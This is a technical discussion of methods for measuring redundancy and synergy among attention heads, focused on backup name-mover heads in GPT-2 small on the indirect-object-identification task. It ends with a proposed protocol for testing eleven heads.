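Holding the other head at 1 corresponds to an intact model. Noise in A alone never changes the output because B still supplies the answer, and likewise for noise in B. Noise in both heads makes the output 0 a quarter of the time, which gives 0.811 bits. R is therefore negative, so two heads that back each other up perfectly appear synergistic. Holding the other head at 0 instead lets each head control the output by itself, which makes R positive.

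These are the values for the earlier AND gate with its resting states swapped. Adding noise to an intact model tests the effect of failures, and the output fails only if both A and B fail.

Holding one head at 0 tests whether the other can produce the output on its own, which is the first step in showing that the two are redundant or degenerate. Holding it at 1 tests whether losing the other matters while the first still works. But if R were calculated only in the intact model, a perfect pair of backups would appear to have no redundancy.

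Gong and colleagues prove a related result using a perfectly dormant backup, which is equivalent to A OR B when the values are 0 or 1. They compare the backup with a head that has no connection to the output. While the primary head works, the two have the same activation, and removing them or making small changes to them has the same effect for both. Any score based only on this information about each head separately must therefore be the same for both, even though only the backup can replace the primary head.

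R avoids this limit, even in the intact model, because it includes noise in both heads at once. If B were irrelevant and the output followed A, R would be 0 instead of −0.811. R can therefore distinguish a backup from a useless head, but its negative sign suggests synergy. The proof also doesn't rule out scores that compare heads with one another. In GPT-2 small, how closely a head's activity follows that of the name movers is a good guide to whether it is a backup, even with nothing removed.

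### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' own method, *conditional co-ablation*, measures a head's effect in both states and takes the difference. The researcher first names a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then does the following for every other head:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how all the logits change.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate the head as well, and record how much further the logits change.
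3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The heads with the highest scores are the likely backups. If A is the primary head in the example above, removing B has no effect while A is intact, but it eliminates the output once A has been removed.

The size of a change is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Mary", with a probability of 0.9, and "John", with 0.1. If removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and leaves the logit of "John" unchanged, the size is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.09. If both logits fall by 1, the probabilities stay the same and the size is zero. If removing a head lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 0.1 in the intact model and by 1 without the primary set, the head's score is the difference between the two sizes, 0.09 − 0.0009, or about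 0.089.

On the IOI task, the method identified the documented backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ranking heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time. The gap was smaller when Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with averages instead of zero, with AUCs of 0.974 and 0.753.

Both the subtraction and the removal of the name movers matter. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an AUC of 0.758, because heads that are important in both states also rank highly. The result also depends on which heads are in the primary set, not just on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the answer and overall change in the output. When they used these as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, worse than chance.

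It also takes little compute. Each of the 141 candidates takes two runs of the model over the set of prompts, and one more run with only the primary set removed brings the total to 283, not counting the run of the intact model. The difference between the two changes in the logits contains the sum of any interactions between a backup and the three name movers, whether individually, in pairs or all together. Measuring only the interactions with individual name movers took 567 runs and gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.927.

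Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, though chance would give fewer than one. Some of the other four may be real backups that the documented list omits. Gong and colleagues compared how much losing the name movers affected the full model and a partial circuit. The gap between the two effects was 0.47 with no backups in the circuit, 0.30 with the documented backups, and 0.24 with the method's eight heads instead.

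The evidence is weaker when the test doesn't rely on the documented list. Gong and colleagues also checked whether the score predicted how much of the repair each head accounted for after they removed name movers or one of three other kinds of head. The relationship was positive in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Unlike R, the score can identify individual backups. But it measures the size of an effect, not its direction, so a head that becomes more harmful after the removal can score as highly as one that becomes more helpful. It also doesn't show whether a backup is a copy of the primary head.

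### Either-or connections and separate measures of synergy

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, also use two starting states, but they classify connections between components instead of scoring heads. Noising runs the model on a normal sentence and replaces a component's activity with its activity on an altered sentence, which in their IOI example has "Alice" in place of the second "John". Denoising runs the model on the altered sentence and restores the component's normal activity.

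If a component needs two inputs at once (an AND gate), corrupting either one changes its output, but restoring only one does not. If either input is enough (an OR gate), corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring one is sufficient. Noising, which corrupts inputs, can therefore find AND gates but misses OR gates, while denoising, which restores inputs, can find OR gates but misses AND gates. Connections that both methods find are classified as ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately. Chen and colleagues checked this classification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections to the same component. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect.

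On the IOI task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from components with the same role, while AND gates usually joined components with different roles. We would expect this if backups were redundant at the level of roles. However, two heads with the same role can still behave differently on other text, and Chen and colleagues didn't test for that.

The classification also depends on how many connections each method keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like parts of AND gates, so Chen and colleagues keep the numbers equal. The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER connections varied with the search method, from nearly equal to a large majority of ADDER. Counting OR gates is therefore not yet a reliable way to measure how redundant a model is.

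Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, come closest to an exhaustive calculation for the IOI circuit. They ran GPT-2 small with all 1,024 on-off combinations of ten heads, replacing the outputs of the heads that were off with averages. For each head, they calculated the gain, or how much turning it on improved the answer, under every combination of the other nine. A head's *unique* contribution is its smallest gain under any combination. Its *redundancy* is its gain on its own minus its smallest gain, and its *synergy* is its largest gain minus its gain on its own.

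This reports redundancy and synergy separately, whereas R gives only the balance between them. But both values still depend on the starting state. In the A-or-B example, turning A on adds 1 if B is off and 0 if B is on. If "on its own" means that B is off, A has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0. If A's own effect is measured by ablating it in the intact model, where B is on, its redundancy is 0 and its synergy is 1. Aghilar and colleagues define a head's own effect as its gain with no other heads active, but they also equate it with the score from ablating that head alone, which researchers normally measure in the intact model. This makes the redundancy and synergy of individual heads difficult to interpret.

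The paper also reports redundancy and synergy for pairs of heads, each scored by the pair's strongest interaction of that kind in any context. The most redundant pair, an induction head and a head that detects repeated names, had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. The three pairs of name movers averaged 0.165 for redundancy and 0.272 for synergy, although the paper describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant.

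None of the ten heads is a documented backup. Aghilar and colleagues interpret the negative unique contribution of head 9.6 as backup behaviour, but 9.6 is one of the three primary name movers. Their experiment is a useful precedent for testing every combination of heads, but it doesn't measure the overlap between the primary heads and their backups.

Partial information decomposition also separates redundancy from synergy, by dividing the information that several elements carry into parts. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports both in an AND gate, where a measure of the balance between them showed only synergy. The same is true of "A or B". When both heads vary at random, the original version of the method gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy, while the balance is −0.19 bits.

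The split depends on the definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to the effects of interventions. This suits ablation better, but the result still depends on the definition of redundancy and can also depend on the state of the system. The number of parts also grows too quickly for a full decomposition of eleven heads to be feasible. Two elements give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579. A decomposition over two blocks, one of name movers and one of backups, would be feasible.

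Albert and colleagues avoid information theory altogether. They represent a system as a network of positive and negative connections, and remove as many connections as possible while preserving every indirect route and its overall sign. If E is the original number of connections and E′ is the number left, their redundancy measure is

1 − E′/E.

An approximate value can be calculated for networks of up to five to ten thousand nodes, and the calculation also shows which connections are unnecessary.

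For a transformer, though, this would mostly measure the architecture. Every head in GPT-2 small can influence every head in later layers, which makes 9,504 connections. If we ignore their signs, all but the 1,584 connections between neighbouring layers have an indirect alternative, so the redundancy is 0.83. It would be the same before training. Adding signs would make the measure depend on what the model had learned, but a head may raise another's activity on one prompt and lower it on the next, so the connection between them may have no fixed sign.

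### A protocol for eleven heads

A researcher can calculate R and D exactly for the three name movers and eight backups by running the model with every combination of these heads. The result depends on the choices in this table, which the researcher should state in advance.

| Choice | Proposed setting |
|---|---|
| Elements | Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0; backups 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9 |
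| Prompts | 96 IOI sentences, with a separate calculation for each |
| Noise | Each perturbed head is on or off with equal probability |
| "Off" | The head's output at the end of the sentence becomes its average on sentences with three unrelated names |
| "On" | The head computes its output as usual, so it can respond to the loss of earlier heads |
| Heads without noise | All on in one calculation and all off in another |
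| Other components | Free to respond, including the final normalisation |
| Output | A random choice between the two names, using the model's probabilities; then a random choice from the whole vocabulary |
| Results to report | The information in all eleven heads together, R and D, with their spread across prompts |

The researcher runs the model 2,048 times on each prompt and records the probabilities. To find the information in a subset of heads, they select the runs in which the heads outside it are all on, or all off, and apply the formula for p and p̄. They then average over subsets of each size to get R and D. The same runs can be used for both resting states and both outputs.

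Gong and colleagues scored all 144 heads on 48 prompts in 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor, with about 290 runs for each prompt. At that speed, the runs for this protocol would take about 80 seconds.

Gong and colleagues' averages are enough for a rough calculation with two blocks, the name movers and the backups. The logit difference is 2.57 in the intact model, 2.29 without the name movers, 2.27 without the backups and 1.27 without either. If "Mary" and "John" are the only options, the probability of "Mary" is 93%, 91%, 91% and 78% respectively. Treating the averages as results for a single prompt gives the following values in bits.

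| Block without noise | Name movers | Backups | Both | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.021 | −0.019 | −0.010 |
| Off | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

The signs reverse, as they do for A or B. The amounts are small because the model still ranks "Mary" above the other name when both blocks are off, so switching them on and off has only a modest effect on the choice of name. With two blocks, D is always half of R, so it adds no information. The calculation with eleven separate heads would also include the overlap within each group.

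If the backups were frozen at their normal outputs, as in Gong and colleagues' experiment, they could not respond, and the information in the name movers would rise from 0.001 to 0.012 bits. A second calculation that freezes all later components and fixes the normalisation would be a useful comparison. The heads' contributions to the logits would then add up, so any remaining R or D would come from converting logits into probabilities.

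The values also need a baseline. Computing them for twenty random sets of eleven other heads from the last three layers would take less than half an hour and would show how much overlap is normal for heads at that depth. It would also help to compare D with R/2, which is always the value of D for exact copies.

Neither measure covers the last step of the test for degeneracy, which is to find a context where the heads' effects differ. The researcher could search for such a context by leaving on only one of the eleven heads at a time and comparing the model's next-token probabilities on other kinds of text. Repeated random tokens would be a good first choice, because the heads already differ there in how closely their attention resembles an induction head's.
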